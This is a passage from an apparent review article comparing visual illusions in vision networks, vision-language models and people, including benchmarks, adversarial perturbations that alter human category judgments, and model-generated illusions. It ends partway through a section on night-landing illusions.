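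Later work supports a role for feedback. Toosi and Miller (2024) repeatedly fed errors back through a classifier trained for robust recognition, and edge-like patterns appeared in its response to a Kanizsa square. But feedback may not be necessary for every related effect. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (Kim, Reif and colleagues, 2019) found that an ordinary classifier internally represents separate fragments somewhat like a complete shape. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) describes a way to link separate edges into a contour without feedback.

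Georgin Jacob and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2021 by measuring how far apart two images are in a classifier's internal code. One test used the Thatcher illusion, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque, but much less so when the whole face is inverted. In trained classifiers, the normal and altered faces were farther apart when upright than when inverted, consistent with the illusion. Left–right mirror images were also closer together than top–bottom ones, just as people see them as more alike. But the classifiers did not process three-dimensional shape or partly hidden objects as people do. People usually notice the overall shape of a figure before its details, and this effect was present in untrained networks but absent after training.

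### Motion adaptation in people, monkeys and networks

The figures discussed so far mislead people at a single glance, but some illusions depend on what a person saw earlier. After someone watches stripes drift to the right, a still object looks shifted to the left. The object's image on the retina is the same as before, so the change must come from the viewer's internal state.

Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, compared this effect in people, monkeys and networks. Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds at first and for another 3 seconds between trials. In each trial, they saw an object, such as a bear or a chair, for a tenth of a second and clicked where its center had been.

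The researchers also recorded from the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the ventral pathway. They fitted a readout that estimated an object's position from cell activity recorded without prior adaptation. They then applied the same readout to activity recorded after the monkeys had watched drifting stripes for 3 seconds.

| Observer or network | Shift after rightward motion | Shift after leftward motion | Difference |
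|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20° left | 0.13° right | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT cortex | 0.71° left | 0.14° right | 0.84° |
| SlowFast (video network) | – | – | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN (network with feedback and memory) | – | – | −0.002° |
| Five object-recognition networks with simulated fatigue | – | – | 0.000° to 0.002° |

Neither people's clicks nor the cortical estimates shifted vertically. In the cortex, only the shift after rightward motion was statistically significant. The difference between the two conditions is a better test because it cancels any drift that affected both equally. This difference was in the same direction as in people but about two and a half times as large. The monkeys' cortical code therefore shifted in the direction of human judgments, but the monkeys did not report where they saw the objects, so whether they had the same percept is unknown.

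An ordinary classifier has no changing internal state, so it can't pass this test. The researchers therefore made the activity of each unit in five object-recognition networks decline as the cortical cells' activity had. The networks' position estimates before and after this adaptation then agreed less closely, to about the same degree as in the cortex. But the estimates didn't shift in a consistent direction, so weaker responses alone don't explain the illusion.

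ConvRNN can carry information from one moment to the next, but it also showed essentially no shift. The SlowFast result is less clear. Its shift was only about 6% of the human one, but it was in the right direction and about five times its standard error, given the spread across the 40 pictures. An earlier conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2024), reported a bias in SlowFast similar to the one in the cortex. The later paper is more detailed, but the change suggests that the result depends on how researchers run the test.

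The researchers also calculated how adaptation had changed the cortical activity and applied that change to three networks' internal codes. The networks' position estimates then shifted as people's do. This shows that the networks' codes can represent the illusion. It doesn't explain how a network could produce the illusion, because the applied change came from brain recordings.

Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), which covers the study published in *Current Biology*, presents the networks' lack of the illusion as a shortcoming. But the networks were right by Gregory's definition, because the objects had not moved. Adaptation may well help people in other situations, but this study did not test that.

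### Whether generators overlook the same errors

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, October 2026) tested whether 25 image and video generators have learned priors like those of people. The procedure adds noise to a picture and measures how badly the generator predicts what has to be removed. A larger error roughly means that the generator assigns the picture a lower probability.

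Raw errors poorly predicted how natural a picture looked to people. For example, removing a shadow can lower the error even though it makes the scene impossible. Fukiage therefore altered pictures by rearranging their existing contents, and subtracted the original's error from the altered version's. People rated the naturalness of the same pictures.

The generators showed the Thatcher illusion. On a standardized scale, the typical generator's response to an altered face fell from 2.24 to 0.84 when the face was inverted, and people's fell from 2.73 to 1.09, a drop of about 60% in both cases. Across individual pairs of faces, the typical generator's responses correlated with people's ratings at 0.75.

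The agreement was weaker for lighting, with a typical correlation of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.64. In one test, two objects swapped shadows. People and generators both responded strongly when the shadow did not match a teapot, whose spout shows which way it faces, but responded less to mismatches for objects without such landmarks. People responded much more strongly than generators to reflections in the wrong color. Larger generators responded more strongly to incorrect reflections, but did not match people's responses any better.

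These results concern which errors people and networks overlook, not whether they misjudge a length or a shade of gray. They are still relevant to adversarial examples, because a change that neither people nor generators treat as unnatural could mislead both.

### Task, training data, feedback and memory

The table sorts the main results by four features that might explain them. "Memory" here means that earlier images can affect the response to the current one.

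| Task | Training data | Feedback | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise or blur | Photographs | No | No | Many brightness and color illusions, some unlike human ones |
| Estimate reflectance | Computer-generated objects | No | No | Most lightness illusions, but not White's |
| Rebuild pictures from edges | Photographs | No | No | A wide range of lightness illusions |
| Classify objects | Labeled photographs | No | No | Thatcher illusion, but no illusory contours in the 2018 test |
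| Reconstruct pictures, then classify shapes | Photographs, then shapes | Yes | No | Illusory squares |
| Predict the next frame (PredNet) | Video | Yes | Yes | Rotating snakes in some copies |
| Recognize actions (SlowFast) | Video | No | Yes | Very small position shift after motion |

The task a network is trained on seems to matter most for illusions of brightness and color. Ranka and Chopra compared two networks that process images in much the same way, one trained to remove noise and the other to classify objects. The difference between internal responses to identical regions, relative to how much it varied between pictures, was about 2.5 times as large in the noise-removing network. However, an untrained copy of that network produced a difference as large as the trained one's, so some of the effect may come from the network's structure.

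The experiments on illusory squares and on White's illusion suggest that training data matter too. But the ten copies of PredNet had the same structure, task and training videos, and still gave different results. Chance differences in training can determine whether a network has an illusion, so a result from one trained network is weak evidence about other networks of the same type.

Researchers can also train networks on people's answers to illusion figures. Yang and colleagues describe networks that learned to copy these answers and sometimes exaggerated the illusion. This shows that a network can represent the illusion, but it does not explain why people see it, because the errors were part of the training data.

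### Shared mechanism or shared image statistics

If a network and a person make the same error, they may process the image in the same way. Or they may process it differently but make the same error because both have adapted to the same regularities in natural images. A single shared illusion isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The lightness results show how difficult the choice is. The network that estimates reflectance and the one that rebuilds pictures from edges both reproduce the Koffka illusion, in which the two halves of a gray ring seem to differ in shade when they lie on different backgrounds and a border divides them. At most one of these tasks needs to resemble what human vision does. The sharpening filter described earlier would also make a gray look darker on white, even if an engineer chose its weights without using photographs. Some agreement between people and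 networks may therefore come from comparing a point with its surroundings, which is a very common operation.

Evidence that two systems produce an illusion through the same mechanism has to come from testing variations of the figure. If the mechanism is shared, a change that weakens the illusion in one system should weaken it in the other. PredNet failed that test with a gray version of the Rotating Snakes illusion. It also lacked the response delays that seem to matter for the illusion in people.

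Researchers could test whether an illusion comes from image statistics by training identical networks on sets of images with different statistics. Corney and Lotto did this on a small scale with flat and three-dimensional scenes. A stronger test would reverse a regularity in the images, for example by usually giving surfaces in shadow darker paint as well. The illusion should weaken or reverse in those networks if it comes from the statistics of the training images, and stay much the same if it comes from the network's structure.

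## Illusions in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so researchers can ask it which of two lines looks longer. The answer is harder to interpret, because these models learn from web pages that show the Müller-Lyer figure with its name and the explanation that the lines are equal. A model that answers "the top line" may process the picture somewhat as people do, or it may match the picture to a famous figure and repeat what people write about it. The answer "they are equal" is also ambiguous, because it could come from an accurate comparison or from the same web pages.

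### Early benchmarks

In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) built one of the first tests of visual illusions in vision-language models, with 1,600 items based on 100 images. In one task, a model compared two identical objects with and without misleading surroundings. The humanlike answers were "different" with the surroundings and "same" without them. Many answers were unusable because the models called the objects different even without the surroundings. Larger models gave humanlike answers more often, which could reflect either better vision or better memory.

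Two larger benchmarks followed in 2024, HallusionBench by Tianrui Guan and colleagues and *IllusionVQA* by Haz Shahgir and colleagues. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) lists a top score of 31.4% on HallusionBench, for GPT-4V, and reports 71.5% on IllusionVQA for the later o4-mini. Both scores are hard to interpret. HallusionBench mixes classic illusions with altered versions, so a low score could come from errors on either. One IllusionVQA item asks which car is largest in a street scene where all the cars cover equal areas of the picture. "All the same" is correct if the question is about size in the picture, but in a real street the farthest car would be the largest.

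### Illusions where there are none

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, gave eight models ten famous figures and altered versions in which nothing was misleading, such as Müller-Lyer lines of obviously different lengths or an ordinary duck in place of the duck-rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini did best on the real illusions, but they also treated most of the altered versions as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began by calling the picture a visual illusion. They described some of the plain control images as illusions too. Ullman tested no people and scored the answers himself.

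*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) also tested 52 people, and asked separately how a figure is and how it appears. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 images, or 75%, compared with 62.5% for people. The researchers then changed the figures so that, for example, the disc that looked larger really was larger. People's most common answers were all correct. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 3 of the 21 changed images, and usually said that the discs looked different but were equal. Claude 3.5 got none of its 17 right. Memory of famous figures doesn't fully explain Claude's failure, because it answered both questions correctly for only 12% of the same images after the researchers removed the elements that induce the illusion.

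Two later studies tested models on original illusions and on altered versions that contain a real difference. Vo and colleagues used six illusions, and *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 27. A model that always gave the textbook answer would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions.

| Study | Model | Originals correct | Altered versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
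| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models | 78% | 24% |
| Vo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43% | 66% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 92% | 4% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% |

GPT-5 comes close to the textbook pattern, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 do not, so recall doesn't explain every model's answers. Sun and colleagues also removed the inducers, leaving only plain shapes. GPT-5 was 97% accurate when the shapes were equal and 52% accurate when they were unequal. Its drop on the illusion figures was about twice as large. In another test, they showed only the surrounding circles of the Ebbinghaus figure and asked whether the two orange discs were the same size. GPT-5 gave the usual answer, "yes", although the picture contained no orange discs.

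The altered figures work much like natural adversarial examples, since nobody optimized them against the models. A drawing that resembles the Ebbinghaus figure nearly always has equal discs, just as a hummingbird feeder usually has a hummingbird nearby. A prior for equal discs could outweigh some evidence that they differ, as the prior for normal faces does with the hollow mask, but a large, clear difference should overcome it. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 0–5% however large the difference was, even at sizes that people detect about 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the plain shapes also fell as the difference grew, which is puzzling because larger differences should be easier to detect.

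Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by direct visual perception. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on the altered versions but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. The researchers describe this as a switch from memory to visual analysis, but accurate visual analysis would have found the original shapes equal. With the same instruction, GPT-5 was right about equal shapes every time when there were no inducers, so the inducers must have changed its answers, as they would in a person with the illusion. The scoring did not record which shape GPT-5 judged larger, so its errors may not have gone in the same direction as human errors. The instruction may also have led it to report how the shapes looked rather than their actual sizes.

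Engineers have tried to prevent these errors. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave models image-processing tools and found that a model could mark up a picture accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from its own marks. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes a system that edits the picture until the illusion is gone. This may improve answers, but it doesn't show how a model processes the original figure.

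### The instruction ladder

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested whether answers depend on the inducers and on what the prompt says about the figure. Eiji Watanabe, who had earlier shown the rotating snakes to PredNet, drew 25 illusions in three versions: normal, reversed and control. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the two lines exchange fins. Four drawings of each version gave 300 images. He asked about each image at eight "rungs":

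| Rung | Content of the prompt |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact: the line that the illusion makes look shorter is slightly longer |
| 0 | Only the question of which line looks longer |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | The question of which line is *actually* longer |
| 3 | The information that this is an illusion |
| 4 | The kind of illusion |
| 5 | The name of the illusion |
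| 6 | The truth: the lines are the same length |

On every rung except 2, the question is how the picture looks. Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without "thinking" (reasoning before the answer). Three wordings of each prompt and 16 repetitions bring the total to 115,200 answers for each of these four settings, or 460,800 in all.

Thirteen of the figures ask the model to choose a side. For these, Watanabe set aside answers of "same" and calculated

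D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers),

combining the normal and reversed images. Suppose a model always says "top". It picks the illusion side on every normal image and the wrong side on every reversed one, so D is 0.5. A model that always follows the inducers has a D of 1. One that follows them 70% of the time and otherwise says "top" picks the illusion side on 100% of the normal images and 70% of the reversed ones, for a D of 0.85.

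The other 12 figures come with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. He called an effect stimulus-driven when either measure was reliably above its chance level.

| Model | Illusion answers at rung 2 | Illusion answers at rung 6 | Average D at rung 6 | Stimulus-driven figures at rung 6 |
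|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The model gave almost no illusion answers to questions about the physical fact, but gave them again when asked about appearance, even if the prompt stated the truth first. The warning reduced these answers, but giving the illusion's name and kind did not. The percentages at rung 6 are probably inflated, because the prompt stated that the lines were equal and then asked which looked longer "even so", which encourages the model to pick a side. D is more informative because it depends only on which side the model picked.

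Whenever Sonnet picked a side for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, it followed the inducers, but it showed no consistent direction for the Ponzo figure. On the control images, when Sonnet picked a side, it chose the one the false statement favored about 84% of the time. The false statement had little effect on the illusion images, where Sonnet mostly went against it and picked the illusion side.

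The models gave the illusion answer for five figures even when shown control versions without the illusion. They said that the controls for the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern moved, that the Fraser control was a spiral and that the Kanizsa control contained a triangle, each at least 90% of the time. They also said that the rotating snakes control turned. For that figure, only Haiku's answers did not depend on the stimulus. Sonnet with thinking almost always named the direction predicted by the order of light and dark patches, but it might have worked this out from published explanations, since its D on the neutral question was only 0.61 without thinking.

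Reversal cancels a preference for one side, but it can't rule out every kind of recall. A model that has learned the rule "the line with outward fins looks longer" can find the outward fins in either version, so its D would be 1 even if it estimated both lengths perfectly. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe these figures. The answers about physical fact don't rule out recall either, because "equal" could be the recalled answer. The models did detect real 10% differences, nearly always in three of the four settings, but Watanabe put those differences only in control images, where no inducer could interfere.

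The study also has no human data, so some of the drawings may mislead people less than the literature suggests. Both models come from Anthropic, and the results may not hold for other developers' models.

### Ambiguous images

Researchers can use figures with two correct readings to find where in a model the choice between them happens. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models using the duck-rabbit and 50 newly generated figures that change from one animal to another when turned. The models are less likely to have memorized answers for the new figures. Rotating the duck-rabbit slightly or adding a hint such as "It's Easter" could switch the favored answer. The same hints had almost no effect when a picture showed only the animal that the hint didn't suggest.

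The models usually named just one animal, as people do. Near the balance point of the new figures, one model gave only about 10% probability to answers that named more than one. That probability rose to at least 98% when a real duck and rabbit stood side by side. These results concern single answers, so they don't show that a model's interpretation alternates over time, as a person's does.

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, examined the internal workings of one such model, LLaVA-1.6. Its vision part turns the image into numbers, and its language part uses them to write a caption. Agate found signals for both readings in the vision part for 50 of 69 ambiguous images. These included all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit, even though the model nearly always captioned them as "duck". He concluded that the language part chooses between the readings.

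The test for "both readings" was lenient. A rabbit signal counted if it exceeded the median for pictures of ducks alone, so about half of those pictures would also have passed. Chance could therefore explain many of the 50 cases, but it would produce 12 out of 12 only about once in 4,000 tries. Strengthening the rabbit signal changed a third of the duck-rabbit captions to "rabbit", so the vision part can influence the caption even if it does not determine it.

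### Telling seeing from repeating

A graded test could separate the explanations that Watanabe's study leaves open. Suppose a standard line has outward fins, a comparison line has none, and the fins would make the standard look 16.5% longer to people. The experimenter lengthens the comparison and asks each time which line looks longer:

| Comparison longer by | Length distorted as in people | Recited rule about fins | Accurate measurement |
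|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Standard | Standard | Equal |
| 10% | Standard | Standard | Comparison |
| 25% | Comparison | Standard | Comparison |

Only the first model has a point of subjective equality near 16.5%. Models can also be tested by varying the angle of the fins. *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for neural networks, specifies that the effect should grow as the fins become more acute. A model could not reproduce that trend from the textbook rule alone.

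A model might still have learned typical illusion sizes from published experiments, so the strongest test would use an illusion that nobody had described before the model's training ended. New drawings of old illusions, like Watanabe's, don't meet that condition. The figures Takatsuki and colleagues generated come closer, but another AI model, rather than people, checked whether they were ambiguous.

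These comparisons require testing people on the same images as the models. Shinozaki and colleagues had to drop their Ponzo figure because only 29% of participants saw the lines as different. Watanabe's Ponzo figure may have been just as weak, in which case Sonnet's failure to show the illusion would match human vision. Watanabe has released the drawing code, so other researchers can measure the illusions in people.

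## Images optimized on models to create illusions for people

Researchers can also turn these tests around and use a model to find new illusions for people. This is the closest human parallel to an adversarial attack. Nobody can compute which changes would most mislead a living person, so researchers run the search on a model and then check whether the result works on people:

1. Choose a model to take the viewer's place.
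2. Turn the desired percept into a score that a program can calculate from the model's response.
3. Change the image repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise the score.
4. Show the result to people who don't know the intended effect.

The last step matters because the search exploits the model's peculiarities as well as any errors it shares with people. Suppose a model's predicted effect for an image is the real effect on people plus an error specific to the model, and that the two vary independently and equally around zero. Images with a predicted effect of 10 will then have an average real effect of 5. A longer search may find an image with a predicted effect of 20, but on average half of that will still be the model's error.

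### Brightness and color

In *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues pasted two identical gray squares onto backgrounds drawn by a generator network. They passed each picture through a second network they had trained to remove noise and blur, and scored it by the difference in brightness between the two squares in the output. A third network penalized backgrounds that didn't look like real textures.

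Ten people then viewed 100 of these pictures and reported which square looked lighter, or that they saw no difference. They saw the intended illusion 69.5% of the time, the opposite one 7.7% of the time and no difference 22.8% of the time. The researchers had picked the pictures at random from those that the model counted as illusions, rather than choosing the best ones by eye.

For half of the pictures, the search used an older model of human brightness perception, built from fixed filters, instead of the network. Those pictures worked about as well as the network's (71.2% against 67.8%). A model can therefore generate brightness illusions without having learned anything from photographs.

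When the researchers removed the network that judged backgrounds, the search repeatedly produced a version of the textbook contrast figure, known since the nineteenth century, with one gray square on white and the other on black. The textured backgrounds were new, but they probably work through the same contrast effect. The method also generated color illusions and figures in which one striped patch should look higher in contrast than another. The researchers did not include these in the experiment and acknowledge that the figure with diagonal stripes doesn't work on people.

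In *Color Visual Illusions*, Hirsch and Tal (2020) based their search for illusions on image statistics. Their tool estimates how likely a small patch is to occur in real-world images, and they use these likelihoods to explain known lightness and color illusions. Running the tool in reverse creates illusions in natural images. Their abstract mentions no test on viewers. According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews (*Color Visual Illusions*, 2020), one reviewer thought the paper overstated how general the model is.

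In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used a diffusion model to place brightness and color illusions in realistic scenes. The user describes a scene in words and marks where the identical patches should go. At each step of noise removal, the program adjusts the unfinished picture to bring the average color of each marked region closer to the color people are meant to see. It also adjusts the picture to keep the patches from looking out of place. The researchers report that the finished pictures also fooled people in experiments.

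### Evolved motion illusions

In *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021) searched for still images that appear to move. In place of a human viewer, they used PredNet, a video-predicting network that Watanabe had earlier tested on the rotating snakes illusion. They showed it 20 identical frames of a pattern and measured how far the pattern moved in the frames it predicted next. Because the input was still, any predicted motion was an error. An evolutionary algorithm kept the patterns with the best scores, changed them at random and tested them again.

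When the search rewarded large predicted motion, some early patterns made PredNet predict motion where people saw none. By trial and error, the researchers arrived at a score that gives 70% of its weight to whether the predicted motions agree in direction and 30% to their size, and that rejects patterns with fewer than 24 moving points. Human judgments about what works therefore influenced the search before the formal test.

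In that March 2025 test, 293 people rated ten images from 0 (no motion) to 5. The researchers divided each person's ratings by that person's highest rating. The median was 1 for the rotating snakes and 0.25 for the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, an older figure of the same kind. The evolved black-and-white patterns meant to rotate scored slightly higher than the Fraser-Wilcox illusion. The evolved color patterns had a median of 0, although about a third of participants saw some motion in them. Almost nobody saw motion in the control image.

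Predicting the direction of the motion is a stricter test, and PredNet did poorly on it. It predicted that four of the patterns would appear to expand or contract, but only one looked that way to most of the people who saw it move. In the other three, people mainly saw rotation.

The search also often produced something close to a version of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion that Akiyoshi Kitaoka drew in 2011. When limited to pure black and white, it always produced another of Kitaoka's patterns, although most people in the survey saw no motion in the evolved copy. These matches are less surprising because the researchers had fixed the layout in advance as concentric bands, much like those in the rotating snakes.

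Sinapayen and Watanabe conclude that illusory motion may come from the brain's predictions. The survey shows that PredNet can help find motion illusions, but it is weak evidence for that explanation. The retrained copies of PredNet in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023) gave conflicting results for the rotating snakes, so a search with another copy might have produced quite different patterns.

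### Visual anagrams

A visual anagram is a picture that shows one thing as it stands and another when someone turns it, flips it or rearranges its pieces. Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, make them with an ordinary text-to-image diffusion model. At each step, such a model estimates which part of the picture is noise and removes some of it. To make a rabbit that becomes an elephant when turned upside down, the method goes through these steps 30 to 100 times:

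1. Estimate the noise in the current picture, using the prompt "a rabbit".
2. Turn the picture upside down and estimate the noise again, using the prompt "an elephant".
3. Turn the second estimate back, so that both estimates refer to the same pixels.
4. Average the two estimates and use the result to remove some noise.

For N views, the combined estimate is

ε̃ = (1/N) Σ vᵢ⁻¹(ε(vᵢ(x), yᵢ)),

where x is the current picture, vᵢ is a view such as a half-turn, vᵢ⁻¹ undoes it, yᵢ is the prompt for that view and ε is the model's noise estimate. If the two estimates for a pixel are 0.6 and 0.2, the method uses 0.4. Over many steps, the picture tends toward marks that suit both prompts. In one picture with three views, the same spot is a teddy bear's nose, a rabbit's eye and a rock in a waterfall.

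Averaging can also produce an image that is a weak compromise between the prompts. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) attributes this to the prompts requiring conflicting shapes and diluting each other's meaning, and proposes a faster method intended to correct both problems.

Only some transformations work, because the diffusion model needs noise that has a fixed strength and is independent from pixel to pixel. Flips, quarter-turns and jigsaw rearrangements only move pixels, so they preserve both properties. Geng and colleagues prove that a linear transformation preserves both if and only if it is orthogonal, meaning it leaves the straight-line distance between any two images unchanged.

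This condition rules out pictures like the dress. Geng and colleagues tried to make one by using a change in white balance, which multiplies pixel values by a constant, as the second view. Multiplying by 1.5 would also make the noise 1.5 times as strong, and the model would treat the excess as part of the picture. Their results were covered in spots. Wallisch and Karlovich had divided viewers as the dress did, using only clogs, socks and colored light.

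Geng and colleagues scored their pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Psychologists have since used visual anagrams in experiments, because both views of an anagram contain exactly the same pixels. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* reports eight experiments with pictures that look like an animal one way up and an object the other, such as a dog and a boot. Whether the picture looked alive affected perception, attention and working memory. *Controlling for everything* used pictures in which a large object, such as an elephant, becomes a small one. Most known effects of an object's usual size remained. These results would be hard to explain if people didn't see the intended objects.

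Geng and colleagues liken their method to making adversarial examples for people. Visual anagrams are closer to the duck-rabbit, because both readings are correct. The change between views is also large, since a half-turn moves nearly every pixel. The individual pictures are new, but artists have long drawn pictures that show something different upside down.

### Small perturbations that change the reported category

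A closer match to an adversarial attack would start from an ordinary photograph and change it slightly so that people put it in a different category. Elsayed and colleagues, and others after them, had slightly shifted people's judgments with perturbations computed on standard networks, using brief viewing or forced choices. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by computing the perturbations on networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

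Their networks were versions of ResNet-50. Starting from a photograph, the program changed the pixels in small steps in the direction that most raised the network's error, or most raised its score for a chosen category. After each step, it scaled the total change back if its L2 norm exceeded the budget. The main results are for a budget of 30:

| Change to a color image of 224 by 224 pixels | L2 norm |
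|---|---|
| Usual upper limit in studies of attacks on networks | 3 |
| 8/255 at every pixel value | 12.2 |
| Main budget in this study | 30 |
| Typical distance between two photographs | 130 |
| From all black to all white | 388 |

If the program spread an L2 change of 30 evenly, every pixel value would move by about 20 steps on the 0–255 scale, 2.5 times the 8/255 limit. An L2 budget also allows some pixels to change much more than others. The perturbations are therefore large by the standards of research on classifiers, though small compared with the distance between two photographs.

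The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. At a budget of 30, about 90% of answers did not name the animal in the original photograph. When the program targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. These figures include a correction for inattentive answers.

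Two comparisons show that the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Perturbations of the same size made with a standard network had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, under the same size limit, didn't work either. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain the result.

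These photographs were therefore much closer to a human decision boundary than people's resistance to random noise suggests. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes with an L2 norm of up to 30 don't change people's answers. People were still harder to mislead than networks. The same amount of disruption took a perturbation about twice as large in people as in a second robust network.

It is less clear that people's answers were wrong, since human judgment is the only standard for what a photograph shows. If a perturbation adds enough dog-like features to a photograph of a bird, "dog" may be a fair description of the new picture. Researchers could test this by giving people unlimited time and asking which animal was in the original. If they answered correctly, the case for calling their first answers errors would be stronger.

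Later work has used similar perturbations for other purposes. *L-WISE* (2024) used them to make training images easier for learners to categorize, and gradually reduced this help. This, combined with showing easier images first, improved learners' accuracy on unaltered images. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used the approach to change activity in the visual cortex of other primates, rather than people's answers. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studied models fitted to human brain scans, and also found that robust networks resembled the brain more than standard ones did.

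### Where robust networks and people disagree

A network that can guide such changes must share some of people's sensitivities, but it may still classify other images quite differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images that two robust networks classified differently. A generator network produced the images, and the search adjusted the generator's inputs until, for example, one classifier labeled the image "lion" and the other labeled it "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 such images, with no time limit.

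Each of the four classifiers in the search agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. People mostly agreed with each other on what they saw, and a person's choice matched the majority answer of the other viewers about 86% of the time.

The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. Every answer agreed with one of the two classifiers and disagreed with the other, so the four rates had to average about 50% whatever people chose. The informative result is that no classifier stood out. If one had matched human vision, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

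Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer measure because they were not used in the search. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted perturbations agreed with people no more often than the rest did.

This is compatible with the study by Gaziv and colleagues, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training photographs, and the generated images could lie much farther away. Reznik and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist L∞ changes of 4/255, whereas the networks whose images affected people most in the earlier study were trained to resist L2 changes. Gaziv and colleagues found that images from networks trained with an L∞ limit affected people significantly less.

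A search can also find images that people disagree about. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits near the decision boundaries of classifiers, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, and more than half of the images drew some disagreement. One classifier's uncertainty about an image at first hardly predicted how much people disagreed about it (rank correlation 0.08), but the correlation rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained the classifier on people's answers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the same idea to facial expressions.

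Wei and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each of 18 people and generated digits meant to make two particular people give different answers. The pair split between the two target digits about 3 percentage points more often with these images than with the earlier ones. When they did split, the share of cases in which each person chose the digit meant for them rose by about 12%. These gains are small, but each model learned from only about 500 of that person's answers.

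## Illusions in the cockpit, on the road and at sea

Pilots, drivers and sailors can die when they misjudge what they see, whereas the people Gaziv and colleagues misled with altered photographs lost nothing by their mistakes. Most of the errors made in the cockpit, on the road and at sea come from conditions that no one intended to be misleading, such as a dark runway or fog, much as natural adversarial examples mislead classifiers. In the First World War, however, navies deliberately attacked human vision by painting thousands of ships in "dazzle" camouflage so that submarine crews would misjudge them.

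### The black-hole approach

Airliners usually descend toward a runway at an angle of about 3 degrees. By day, trees, buildings and the texture of the ground help the pilot judge that angle. On a dark night over water or unlit land, the pilot may see only the runway lights. Pilots call this a black-hole approach, and they tend to fly it too low. *Perceived Orientation of a Runway Model in Nonpilots During Simulated Night Approaches*, a 1977 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites studies in which many night landing accidents happened without bad weather.

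One explanation is that pilots keep the runway's visual angle constant. As the aviation site AVweb points out, the angle between the near and far ends of the runway should keep growing on a normal 3° approach. Suppose a runway is 3 km long and the pilot aims for its near end:

| Distance to the runway | Height on a 3° path | Visual angle on that path | Height if the angle stays at 0.69° |
|---|---|---|---|
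| 10 km | 524 m | 0.69° | 524 m |
| 5 km | 262 m | 1.12° | 161 m |
| 2 km | 105 m | 1.80° | 40 m |

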